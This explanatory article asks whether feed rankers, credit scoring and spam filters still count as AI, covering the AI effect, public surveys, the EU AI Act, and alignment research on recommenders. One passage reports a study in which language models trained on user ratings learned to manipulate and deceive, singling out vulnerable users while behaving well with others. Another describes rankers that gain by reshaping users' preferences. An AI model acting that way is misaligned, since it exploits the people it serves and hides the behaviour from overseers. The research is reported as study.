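# Everyday machine learning and the definition of AI: how ranking, credit scoring and content filters fall outside safety research and AI law

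## What are ranking, credit scoring and content filtering systems, and how do they work?

Machine learning builds a program by fitting it to data instead of writing all its rules by hand. Social networks use it to order posts, lenders use it to estimate who will repay a loan, and email providers use it to keep junk out of the inbox. These uses are years old, and credit scoring goes back decades. By 2026 most talk about artificial intelligence (AI) concerns chatbots and agents, and it is not obvious whether the older systems still count as AI. The answer matters to AI safety researchers, who have to choose which systems to study, and to lawmakers who regulate AI, who have to define it.

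The older systems also reach far more people than most of the new ones. According to Meta figures in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026), an average of 3.64 billion people used the company's apps, which include Facebook and Instagram, each day in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than three hundred times the little over 10 million people in the US and Canada who had set up accounts for Muse, the AI agent Meta launched in August. The comparison is rough because Meta's total includes WhatsApp and Messenger, so some of those people may never scroll through a ranked feed, and because Muse was only a couple of months old.

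### Fitting a program to data

A program can calculate welfare benefits without any machine learning. In an invented example, a benefits office pays a single adult €500 a month and takes away 50 cents for every euro the person earns above €200, so someone who earns €600 gets 500 − 0.5 × 400 = €300. Officials chose every number in that formula and a programmer typed them in. A real program may run to hundreds of pages and contain mistakes, but an auditor can trace any payment to a rule that a person wrote.

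With machine learning, developers pick a general kind of formula, collect past cases in which they already know the right answer, and run a procedure that adjusts the numbers in the formula, called weights, until its outputs come close to those answers. The finished mapping from inputs to outputs is the model, which the developers then apply to new cases. People still make many decisions, including which past cases to use, which facts to feed in and what counts as a right answer, but the procedure sets how much each fact matters.

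The formula can be simple or complicated. Logistic regression learns one weight per input and turns the weighted sum into a probability, so anyone with the list of weights can see what pushed a result up or down. Boosted trees are harder to read. Training builds a small flowchart of yes-or-no questions, then another that corrects some of the first one's errors, often continuing for hundreds of rounds, and the model adds up all their outputs. A neural network passes the inputs through layers of weighted sums and may have millions or billions of weights, few of which mean anything on their own.

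A Google product manager explained the company's use of machine learning instead of readable rules to filter email by saying that it finds patterns in large data sets that "humans who create the rules might not catch". The manager, whose post is quoted in CircleID's *Gmail Is Blocking 100 Million More Spam Messages Every Day With AI* (2019), added that machine learning makes it easier to keep up as spammers change their methods.

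### How a feed ranker orders posts

A ranking system is software that orders items by a predicted value. When it personalises the order, people also call it a recommender. The "For You" feed on X (formerly Twitter) is a good example because the company has put much of the code online. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that the company released a new version on 20 January 2026. In May, X (2026) updated the code along with an account of how the parts fit together.

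When someone opens the feed, the software first gathers candidate posts. Some come from accounts the person follows, and others from a search of the whole network for posts that match their past activity. The software then removes duplicates, old posts, posts the person has already seen and posts from accounts they have blocked. Next, a neural network uses the person's history of likes, replies and shares to estimate the probability that they will take each of fifteen actions in response to each remaining post. These actions include liking the post, replying to it, lingering on it, muting its author and reporting it.

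The next step combines the predictions. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight of action × probability of action)

Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. After a few adjustments, such as lowering the scores of an author who appears repeatedly, the software sorts the posts by score and keeps the top ones. A final check removes spam, violent posts and similar content, so this ranking system includes a content filter.

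X adapted the neural network from Grok-1, a language model by the AI company xAI. It is a transformer, the design that underlies chatbots. According to X, the new system has no "hand-engineered" features left, which means that engineers no longer tell it which traits of a post to look at. But somebody at the company still has to choose the weights in the sum, such as how many likes a block should cancel out, because the predictions don't determine them.

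An example with invented numbers shows how much the weights can affect a ranking. Suppose a like has a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a block −50. Post A has a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a block, so it scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.15. Post B is more provocative, with a 4% chance of a like, 5% of a reply and 1% of a block, so it scores 0.04 + 0.50 − 0.50 = 0.04 and ranks below A. If the weight of a block changes to −10, post A scores 0.19 and post B scores 0.44, so B ranks first even though the predictions are the same. Real weights can differ just as widely. In the ranker that Twitter published in 2023, a like counted for half as much as a retweet and a reply for many times more, according to CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter’s open source algorithm*, an analysis from a research centre at New York University.

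### How a credit score works

Credit scoring uses records of earlier borrowers to estimate the risk that an applicant won't repay. The records come from the lender itself or from a credit bureau, a company that collects repayment records from many lenders. The score's developers mark each past borrower as having repaid or defaulted, then fit a model to the records. Facts that often went with default, such as missed payments, get weights that raise the estimated risk. For each new applicant, the software adds up the weighted facts to get a score, which the lender compares with a cut-off. The lender may refuse applicants who miss the cut-off or charge them a higher interest rate.

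Many lenders use a credit scorecard, a table that assigns points to facts about a borrower. The points are added up to give a score of default risk. Developers often get the points by rescaling the weights from a logistic regression. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, gives points on twelve criteria and adds them up on a scale from 100 to 999. PwC Legal reports that a person with no record of payment trouble, such as a default or a debt collection case, gets 264 points on that criterion. Someone who has just resolved such a problem gets 100 points, rising to 135 after a year and 152 after two, which is still 112 points less than a person with no such record. While the problem remains unresolved, SCHUFA calculates no score.

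The new formula replaced one that used about 250 pieces of data. The German consumer federation vzbv (2026) reviewed cases brought to consumer advice centres between March and May 2026. Some people's scores had fallen, in some cases sharply, when SCHUFA switched systems, though their behaviour had not changed. A person's score therefore depends on the model as well as on the person, though complaints to advice centres can't show how common these falls were.

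The standard credit score in the United States is the FICO Score, which dates from 1989 and runs from 300 to 850. According to FICO's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), it is used in most US credit decisions and by 90% of the top lenders. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, estimated that 225.3 million American adults had a scored credit record in 2020, or 87.5% of adults, up from 81.6% ten years earlier, according to MortgagePoint's *CFPB Updates Data on Credit Invisibles*. FICO's competitor VantageScore (2025) counted 41.7 billion uses of its scores in 2024, or roughly 185 for every adult in the regulator's estimate. Loan applications alone could hardly account for that many, but lenders also use scores to manage existing accounts and to choose whom to send offers to.

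### How a spam filter works, and what its threshold does

A content filter is software that blocks, removes or demotes messages or posts it classifies as unwanted. To build one for email, developers start with messages that people have labelled "spam" or "not spam". They then use a fitting procedure to find which features tend to go with each label. Google has spoken of thousands of potential signals, or features, in each email. Filters on social networks work in much the same way with other labels, such as violence or a breach of the site's rules.

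The model gives each new message a number, say between 0 and 1, for how likely it is to be spam. Someone has to set a threshold above which messages go to the spam folder. In an invented example, six wanted messages score 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.30, 0.55 and 0.75, and four spam messages score 0.45, 0.70, 0.92 and 0.99.

| Threshold | Spam that reaches the inbox | Wanted mail that goes to the spam folder |
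|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 6 |
| 0.6 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 6 |
| 0.9 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 6 |

No threshold sorts all ten messages correctly, because some of the wanted messages score higher than some of the spam. Moving the threshold only swaps one kind of error for the other. To reduce both, the developers would need a model that separates the two groups of scores more clearly. A lender setting its cut-off faces the same trade-off between lending to people who default and refusing people who would have repaid.

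Companies sometimes publish only one of a spam filter's two error rates, which are the share of spam it misses and the share of wanted mail it blocks. Gmail, Google's email service, blocks nearly 10 million spam emails a minute, or about 14 billion a day, and stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, according to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*. These figures don't show how much wanted mail is lost, and a filter that blocked every message would stop 100% of spam. Google did once publish the other rate. Somanchi (2015), in *The mail you want, not the spam you don’t*, wrote that less than 0.1% of the mail in an average Gmail inbox was spam and that under 0.05% of wanted mail ended up in the spam folder. Those figures are more than a decade old. If the second still held, fewer than one in every 2,000 wanted messages would be lost, on a service that now has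 3 billion users according to Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*.

### Five systems to test definitions on

A definition of AI is easier to judge when applied to particular cases. The five below differ in technique, age and the harm a mistake does to the person affected.

| Example system | Where its rules come from | Age of the technique | Typical cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural feed ranker | A neural network fitted to users' behaviour | Recent | Small for each post, but repeated for a huge number of people |
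| Logistic-regression scorecard | One learned weight per fact about the borrower | Decades old | A refused or more expensive loan |
| Boosted-tree credit model | Hundreds of small learned flowcharts | Newer than the scorecard | A refused or more expensive loan |
| Trained spam filter | Patterns learned from labelled messages | Decades old | Usually a nuisance, now and then an important message lost |
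| Benefits formula | People wrote all of it | Older than computers | Missing income for someone who may have little else |

The feed ranker uses the same technique as the newest AI products, so it would be strange for a definition of AI to leave it out. The two credit models do the same job for the same lender, and the applicant stands to lose the same loan under either, so a law that treats them differently must do so because of their technique. The spam filter is routine software, and it clearly learns from data. The benefits formula is included as a contrasting case. It does not learn from data, and hardly anyone would call it AI, yet a mistake in it can harm a household more than a badly ordered feed can.

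### Three ways to drop out of view

A system can stop being treated as AI in everyday speech, in research or in law, and any of these can happen without the others. People may stop calling a technique AI once it works and is familiar, a tendency known as the AI effect. Researchers who study the risks of AI may leave the system out of their work. A law on AI may define the term in a way that excludes the system, or may include it but impose no requirements on it.

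The companies that build these systems differ in whether they call them AI. Google still described Gmail's spam blocking as "AI-powered" in January 2026. FICO writes in its annual report that AI powers its software platform, but it attributes its credit score to "proprietary analytic algorithms". Both companies have products to sell, so their wording is weak evidence of how others use the term.

Researchers don't always study a system under the label its company uses. X describes its feed mostly in terms of recommendation and ranking, but *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studies it using the terms of alignment research, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

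A system can meet the definition of AI in the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, and still face no requirements under it. The Act applies only to systems that meet this definition, and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which are not binding, explain how to read it. The guidelines use a trained spam filter as a standard example of an AI system and exclude software that only follows rules written by people, such as the benefits formula. They also exclude some uses of long-established methods such as logistic regression, which makes the scorecard a harder case. Meeting the definition may change little for a company, because the Commission says the "vast majority" of systems that qualify as AI will face no requirements under the Act.

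## Do people stop calling machine learning AI once it is routine?

Many AI researchers think so, and have for more than fifty years, but the evidence is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. Surveys show that many people don't recognise AI in products they use every week, but not that they used to call those products AI. Some may never have thought of a spam filter as AI, for example. Companies also make the question harder to answer, since they have reasons to disown the label at some times and claim it at others.

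### Where the idea comes from

Alan Turing came close to saying in a 1948 report that people stop calling a technology intelligent once it becomes routine. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) recounts that he wrote "we have little temptation to imagine intelligence" in a machine whose behaviour we can explain and predict.

The most quoted version of this idea is "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet", usually called Tesler's theorem. In *CV*, a web page that lists his adages, the computer scientist Larry Tesler dates the remark to about 1970 and says his actual words were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He meant that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that anything a machine or an animal can do must be something else. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and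 colleagues, 2019) quotes a 1971 version by Donald Michie, an early British AI researcher, who described AI as a collective name for problems that nobody yet knows how to solve properly by computer.

Pamela McCorduck, who wrote the AI history *Machines Who Think*, described critics who responded to each new success by saying it wasn't really thinking. She also described an "odd paradox" in which other fields absorb the AI methods that work, leaving AI researchers with only the unsolved problems and making the field look like a failure. The roboticist Rodney Brooks said in 2002 that once people understand how a piece of intelligence works, they dismiss it as mere computation. In 2006 the philosopher Nick Bostrom told CNN that once a technique is useful and common enough, it is no longer called AI.

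People now call all of these remarks descriptions of "the AI effect", but they differ on what makes people stop calling a system AI. For Tesler, the machine only has to succeed at the task. For Turing and Brooks, people have to understand how it did so, and for Bostrom, the technique has to become common. Only Bostrom's version is directly about routine use. The neural feed ranker is very common, but nobody can say what most of its weights mean, so Bostrom's version predicts that people will stop calling it AI, while Brooks's predicts that they won't. Both versions predict that the logistic-regression scorecard will lose the label, because it is common and easy to understand.

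A less cynical explanation is that people learn a task needs less intelligence than they thought. *AI Evaluation* (2014) describes the AI effect as what happens when someone solves a task without "full-fledged intelligence". Before IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, it was reasonable to think that a machine would need something like general intelligence to play chess at that level. Deep Blue did it largely by searching through huge numbers of positions. It seems unfair to accuse people who then stopped treating chess as a test of intelligence of arbitrarily changing the standard.

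All of this is observation by insiders, not measurement. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes an experiment on a related question, in which psychologist Benoît Monin and a colleague named Santoro split about 800 people into two groups. One group read an article about the AI revolution and the other read about trees. Both then rated how essential each of 20 attributes is to being human. The people who had read about AI gave higher ratings to attributes that machines seem to lack, such as personality and morality. That supports Tesler's view of human pride, but the participants did not have to judge whether a piece of software counts as AI.

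### What surveys show about recognition

*Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (Kennedy, Tyson and Saks, 2023) reports the results of a six-question quiz that the Pew Research Center gave to 11,004 US adults in December 2022, two weeks after the release of ChatGPT. Each question offered four options, only one of which used AI, plus "not sure". The hardest question asked which of four email functions uses AI. 51% chose sorting a message as spam, 27% were not sure, and most of the rest chose a wrong answer, such as scheduling an email to send later.

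| Use of AI in the quiz | Share who identified it |
|---|---|
| Fitness trackers that analyse exercise and sleep | 68% |
| Customer service chatbots | 65% |
| Product recommendations based on past purchases | 64% |
| Security cameras that spot an unfamiliar person | 62% |
| Playlist recommendations | 57% |
| Email spam filters | 51% |

The spam figure probably overstates how many people think of spam filters as AI. The wrong options were tasks like sorting emails by date, so someone who had never connected spam filters with AI could still have guessed correctly by picking the option that sounded cleverest.

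The quiz also gives rough evidence against the idea that people stop calling technology AI once it is familiar. If they did, heavy internet users should score lower than people who are rarely online, but 38% of those online "almost constantly" got all six questions right, against 6% of those who go online about once a day or less. Education could explain some of that gap, since 53% of people with a postgraduate degree got all six right, compared with 14% of those with a high school diploma or less. Still, people seem more likely to miss AI because they haven't learned where it is used than because they have stopped applying the word to familiar technology.

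A later survey by Gallup (2025), with the organisation Telescope, covered 3,975 US adults in late 2024. Only 36% said they had used an AI-enabled product in the past week, yet 99% had used at least one of six common types of product that Gallup counts as AI-enabled. *Nearly all Americans use AI, though most dislike it, poll shows* (Axios, 2025) lists these as navigation apps, virtual assistants, weather apps, streaming services, shopping websites and social media. Jones (2025), in *Most people don’t know they’re using AI in their everyday apps*, adds that most people recognised AI in assistants such as Siri, but fewer recognised it in weather apps, maps and streaming.

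Part of the 63-point gap may reflect disagreement about the word "AI" rather than mistakes by Americans. The survey defined AI as "computer systems able to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence", according to Tech Brew's *Many Americans may not be aware they're using AI* (2025). A person using that definition could sensibly answer that showing tomorrow's temperature doesn't qualify. The 99% also depends on Gallup's list. Weather forecasts have traditionally come from physics simulations of the atmosphere, so someone who only checked the weather was not necessarily using machine learning. A Gallup researcher told Axios that people confuse "just a computer program" with what is "truly AI and intelligent", but that contrast is unclear because AI is also a computer program.

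People in Britain may not call some routine systems AI because they have never heard of them, rather than because they have stopped using the label. In a survey of 3,513 UK residents reported by Say (2025), 93% had heard of driverless cars and 90% of facial recognition in policing, but only 18% knew that AI was used to assess welfare claims. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025), which ran the survey with the Alan Turing Institute, notes that AI is already used to judge welfare eligibility and loan repayment, but that these uses get less public discussion.

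In the newest survey, from February 2026, 5,119 US adults were asked to name the first type of AI that comes to mind. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29% named chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction, and 2% social media. Neither spam filters nor credit scoring had its own category. These answers don't show what people would refuse to call AI, since a person who answers "chatbots" may well agree that a feed ranker is AI too.

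The same researchers also track how often people say they interact with AI. The share saying less than several times a week rose from 44% in December 2022 to 50% in February 2024, even though AI was spreading throughout, and then fell to 34% by February 2026. ChatGPT's fame may have led some people to reserve the word "AI" for chatbots, and the share may have fallen again as those people began using chatbots. If so, older systems lost the label because something newer took it, which is not the process Tesler or Brooks described. But a six-point rise between two surveys is weak evidence, and the other questions people answered beforehand may have affected it.

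### How researchers and policy documents use the word

Experts seem readier than the public to call routine systems AI. In 2019 Krafft and colleagues asked 98 AI researchers whether each of six technologies is based on AI. The share who agreed at least somewhat was 80% for automated licence plate readers (a fairly mundane police tool), 74% for software that compares booking photos, 93% for Siri and 60% for the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner. Only 11% agreed for an infrared camera, and nobody did for binoculars. Earlier work by three members of the same team found that city government employees did not class the plate readers or the photo software as AI or machine learning, even though these tools rely on character and face recognition, both classic AI problems.

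This may be the closest the published data come to showing the AI effect, and it concerns people whose job includes deciding which technologies need oversight. But there are no earlier data on these employees, who may never have regarded plate readers as AI.

Krafft and colleagues then compared the definitions of AI that researchers use with those in policy documents. They separated definitions that compare machines with people from those that compare machines with an ideal, such as achieving a set goal. In a second survey, about two-thirds of 86 researchers preferred definitions based on an ideal. In 40 policy and ethics documents that governments, companies and non-profits published between 2017 and 2019, 57% of the definitions compared AI with human thought or behaviour. Fifteen of the documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

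They favour definitions that describe what a system does, such as making predictions or recommendations towards goals that people have set, because they argue that definitions based on likeness to humans best fit hypothetical future machines. A policymaker who pictures a humanlike machine will worry about what it might one day do and overlook a licence plate reader that police already use.

The surveys show that definitions of AI differ in wording, but they give weaker evidence that this changes which systems are covered. A definition that mentions humans can still be broad. One example in the study, from the Alan Turing Institute, covers anything that would "require intelligence when done by humans", which surely includes sorting a stranger's mail into wanted and unwanted letters. The EU's definition at the time, which the researchers classed as the ideal kind, required "some degree of autonomy",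 and a lender could argue that its scorecard has none. Finding out which definitions exclude routine systems requires applying them to particular systems, which the researchers did not do for the documents they read.

### Disowning the label and claiming it

In July 2023 policyholders sued the US health insurer Cigna over its PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") software. They alleged that it let Cigna's doctors refuse payment in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, according to Akin's *Cigna Faces Class Action Lawsuit Regarding Automated Claims Decisions* (2023). The suit drew on a ProPublica investigation in which a former Cigna executive called PxDx "a system built to deny claims".

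Three days after the filing, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as "software (not artificial intelligence or an algorithm)". Its reasons were that the program only checks whether a treatment's code matches one of the diagnosis codes in Cigna's published coverage policy, and that it is used for about 50 cheap procedures, such as vitamin D tests. In a longer defence, Cigna called it "simple sorting technology" that had been in use for more than a decade. It also said that 94% of the claims PxDx checks are paid automatically and that the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it.

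If that description is accurate, Cigna was right that PxDx isn't AI, because people wrote its list of matching codes, which puts it in the same group as the benefits formula. The claim that it isn't an algorithm is wrong, since an algorithm is any fixed series of steps for getting from an input to a result. The software's age doesn't help Cigna's case either, because a learned model can also be ten years old, although the European Commission's guidelines also give some weight to a method's long use. Nothing suggests that Cigna ever called PxDx AI, so this isn't a case of the AI effect. It does show a company using "not AI" to make a consequential system sound harmless. The press made the opposite mistake, with headlines such as Medical Economics' *Cigna using AI to reject claims, lawsuit charges* (2023). The label made little difference to the lawsuit, which was about whether a doctor had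 properly reviewed each claim.

Companies looking for customers or investors, by contrast, have an incentive to describe their products as AI. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid a combined $400,000 in penalties over false claims about their use of AI. In April 2025 US prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with defrauding investors. They alleged that Nate claimed to complete purchases with AI while workers in the Philippines did much of the job by hand. These cases don't show how often companies exaggerate, but they are evidence against the idea that people only ever apply the word AI to fewer things over time.

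### How to tell the explanations apart

Many people don't think of feeds, maps or spam filters as AI. It is mostly unknown whether they once did, and the answer may differ from system to system. Credit scorecards may never have been called AI, because they use logistic regression, which came from statistics. Google, at least, still describes Gmail's spam filter as AI.

Pew could test fairly cheaply whether people stop calling a system AI, because it surveys a standing panel and could give the same people its 2022 quiz again. If many of those who identified the spam filter as AI in 2022 no longer did, that would be evidence of the AI effect, provided the drop was larger than guessing alone would usually produce. For older systems such as spam filters, researchers could also count how often news stories and product manuals called them AI in each year since they appeared.

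An experiment could separate Bostrom's explanation from Brooks's. Researchers would describe the same unfamiliar system to several groups, telling some that it is new and others that everyone has used it for a decade, and would explain how it works to half of each group. If people are less likely to call the system AI when told it has long been in use, that favours Bostrom. If they are less likely to call it AI after learning how it works, that favours Brooks, or the view that people are correcting an earlier mistake about what the task requires. If the explanation makes them more likely to call it AI, the low recognition in today's surveys probably comes from people not knowing how the products work.

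## Does AI alignment research cover these systems?

Alignment research covers feed rankers much more than credit models or spam filters, because feed rankers are a good example of the problem that alignment researchers study. The official bodies and laws that deal with AI safety mostly leave out all three.

### Clicks as a stand-in for what people value

Alignment researchers worry about systems that do well on the measure their developers chose but badly on what the developers wanted. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a post worth someone's time, so companies train feed rankers to predict things they can count, such as clicks, likes or minutes spent. These measures often agree with the real goal, since people click on things they like. But when software searches thousands of posts for the most clickable ones, it tends to find posts that people regret clicking on.

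*What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) calls the task of aligning recommendations with the goals of users, designers and society as a whole the "recommender alignment problem". One of the earliest examples it describes is clickbait. Ranking by clicks favoured posts with attention-grabbing titles, whether the posts were good or not. Companies such as Yahoo and Facebook responded by also measuring how long people stayed on a page before coming back. Facebook and others later trained models on posts that people had labelled as clickbait, which worked better than hand-made measures alone.

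Stray and his co-authors object that companies fix problems one at a time, often after they have become widespread, and notice only those their designers can see. A fix can also cause a new problem. Switching from counting clicks to counting time in the app, for example, may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. They suggest borrowing from alignment research instead, for example by showing people a summary of the past month's recommendations and asking how well those matched their goals. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) then widened the discussion to other disciplines.

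Users, companies and society want different things. A company that earns its money from advertising may be happy with a ranker that keeps people scrolling. In that case the ranker is already aligned with its owner, and better training methods won't help unless the owner wants something else.

The alignment problem applies less well to the other example systems. A credit model predicts default, which is close to what the lender wants to know, and a spam filter learns from people's judgments of which mail they don't want. Both can be inaccurate or unfair, but the gap between measure and goal is smaller. The benefits formula doesn't optimise anything.

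### An incentive to change the user

A feed ranker also affects the people whose behaviour it predicts. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) pointed out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a recommender can become more accurate by making users more predictable rather than by getting better at prediction. For example, it might change their interests or drive away those whose clicks are hardest to predict.

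They built a simple test of when training exploits this. In each round, a program guesses two random numbers that are both zero on average, and its error is the sum of the two squared mistakes. Guessing zero for both minimizes the expected error within a single round, but guessing more than 0.5 for the second number makes the first number exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, always guessing zero gives an average error of 1 + 1 = 2. Always guessing zero for the first number and just over 0.5 for the second increases the error on the second but eliminates the error on the first after the first round, for an average of about 0 + 1.25 = 1.25.

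Programs trained in the ordinary way didn't learn this trick, because ordinary training only responds to the error in the current round. The researchers then added a method in which several programs learn side by side and copies of the best fifth regularly replace the worst fifth. This favours programs whose earlier guesses made later rounds easier, and some of them learned the trick. In a simulated news service, recommenders trained this way changed users' interests faster and to a greater extent. Moving the programs between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own changes, solved the problem in the simple tests but did not work well in the news simulation.

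The researchers built the simulation to have recommendations change users, so it can't show that real feeds do. It does show that a company could introduce the incentive by accident, without changing what it trains the ranker to predict. A company that tests several versions of its feed for weeks and keeps the one that holds users longest is arguably doing something similar by hand.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied rankers trained to maximise engagement over a long period instead of the next click. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content exists for them, so such a ranker can score better by moving people towards those tastes. To measure this, the researchers compare the preferences a user develops under the ranker with "safe" preferences, such as those the same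 user would have developed by seeing random items:

D = Σ (engagement under the new preferences − engagement with the same items under the safe preferences)

The sum runs over all the items the user chose. Suppose a political video now scores 0.9 with a user but would have scored 0.4 if the user had been shown random videos for months. That video adds 0.5 to D. Developers can then train the ranker to keep D low and engagement high.

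In a simulation, the ranker trained for long-term engagement scored 35% worse on the researchers' measure than one that considered only the next choice. The short-term ranker scored 40% worse than one trained with the penalty. Random items are an odd standard, though, because a ranker that introduces someone to jazz they come to love would also get a high D. The researchers accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes, and they noted that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation real recommenders cause.

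Researchers soon applied the same ideas to chatbots. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to get good ratings from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to target them and behave properly with everyone else. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) sets out the general problem mathematically. Standard theory gives a person one fixed reward function, R, which scores every outcome. The paper replaces it with a family of functions, R_θ, where θ stands for the person's current preferences, which the AI's actions can change. The same outcome can then be good by a person's old preferences and bad by their new ones, so developers have to decide which preferences should count.

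### What experiments on real feeds found

Most of this early work used simulations or examples from companies. Researchers have since run large experiments on real feeds, some with support from alignment researchers.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025) tested whether Twitter's ranker showed people what they said they wanted. The researchers collected the top ten tweets from each person's ranked feed and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed, then showed the person these tweets in random order and asked about each one. People rated the ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher (a standard deviation measures how much the ratings normally vary), and they rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 lower. The ranked tweets also expressed more anger,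 by 0.47 standard deviations. Twitter's own tests had shown that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed, so for political tweets, at least, engagement was a poor guide to what people said they wanted.

Ranking by what people say they want has its own problems. Re-sorting the tweets by people's answers reduced anger and hostility, but mostly because people saw fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. But each person's ranking drew on only about twenty tweets, so there may have been few friendly ones from the other side to show.

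The Center for Human-Compatible AI, an alignment research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, funded the study. The centre also ran a competition, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024), with $60,000 in prizes for better ranking algorithms. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested three of the entries and two rankers of their own on real users, and report the results in their paper *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. One ranker moved constructive posts up, and another also moved insults and outrage down. A third added news from 95 sources. The other two replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties or to challenge stereotypes about them.

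They used a browser extension to change people's feeds, so they didn't need the platforms' cooperation. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues had already used this method on X in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), which *Science* published as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). A language model scored political posts on eight traits, including partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. The extension moved posts with at least four of these traits down the feed for some users and added more such posts for others. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues took a simpler approach in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), paying people to use either X's ranked feed or its chronological one.

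| Experiment | Users | Platform and length | Effect on feelings about the other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | 806 | Twitter, surveys over two weeks in 2023 | Worse after reading ranked tweets, by 0.17 standard deviations |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 | X, 7 weeks in 2023 | No significant effect on polarisation |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 | X, 10 days in 2024 | 2.11 degrees warmer with fewer hostile posts, 2.48 colder with more |
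| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 | Facebook, Reddit and X, 6 months in 2024–25 | Gap between feelings about own and other party 1.5 degrees smaller |

The degrees are points on a scale from 0 to 100 on which people rate how warmly they feel about a party. Piccardi's team compares its effects to about three years of the rise in hostility between American parties, but the 95% confidence interval for the 2.11-degree improvement runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be tiny. The six-month experiment reduced its overall index of polarisation by only 0.027 standard deviations. It had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Its extension couldn't change feeds in mobile apps, so a platform that adopted these rankers might see larger effects.

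Less hostile feeds don't seem to reduce engagement much. Piccardi's team found no significant change, and in the six-month experiment people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X.

The most worrying result probably comes from Gauthier and colleagues, even though they found no change in polarisation. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one moved 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative views on policy and current events. About 25% of them called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. The researchers think this is because the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after they left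 it. This could also explain why an earlier experiment that turned off ranking on Facebook and Instagram found no political effects.

That is evidence that a ranker caused lasting changes in its users, as Krueger and Carroll feared, but it doesn't show that training rewarded the ranker for those changes. They could be a side effect of showing people whatever they were likely to engage with. To test for an incentive, researchers would have to compare the effects on real users of rankers trained for short-term and long-term engagement, which none of these experiments did. X has also replaced its ranker since 2023, so the current one may have different effects.

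### How much attention these systems get

Two recent studies describe what AI safety researchers work on, though neither sorts papers by whether they concern feeds, credit or spam. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews 383 papers collected by November 2023. The largest group is about noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled data and unusual inputs. Other papers deal with people who deliberately try to fool a model, as spammers do with a filter. Much of this research could therefore help developers of spam filters or credit models.

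But the review probably overstates how much safety research concerns such systems. It searched for papers containing variants of "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" is common throughout machine learning. It also excluded papers about narrow applications that offered no broader lessons, so it doesn't measure how many researchers work on one bank's credit model or one company's spam filter.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, suggest that much of the relevant work is labelled AI ethics rather than AI safety. They describe safety research as concerned with control and catastrophic risk, and ethics research with fairness, accountability and present harms. Among 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, they found 6,442 on AI safety or ethics. By keyword, 2,874 of these were only about safety, 2,959 only about ethics and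 609 about both. Research on bias in lending would normally count as ethics, so someone who reads only safety papers could easily miss it.

The study also found that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field. The divide is only partial, though, because 51% of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields. The study covered twelve conferences, none of which specialises in recommender systems, and left out journals, although *PNAS Nexus*, *Science* and *Nature* published three of the four feed experiments above. It therefore misses much of the research on feeds.

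The official summaries of AI safety research are narrower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) was written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It covers only general-purpose AI, which it defines as AI that can perform many tasks "rather than being specialised for one specific function or domain". This definition excludes all five example systems, however advanced their techniques. It includes AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of molecules, because scientists can adapt it to other tasks.

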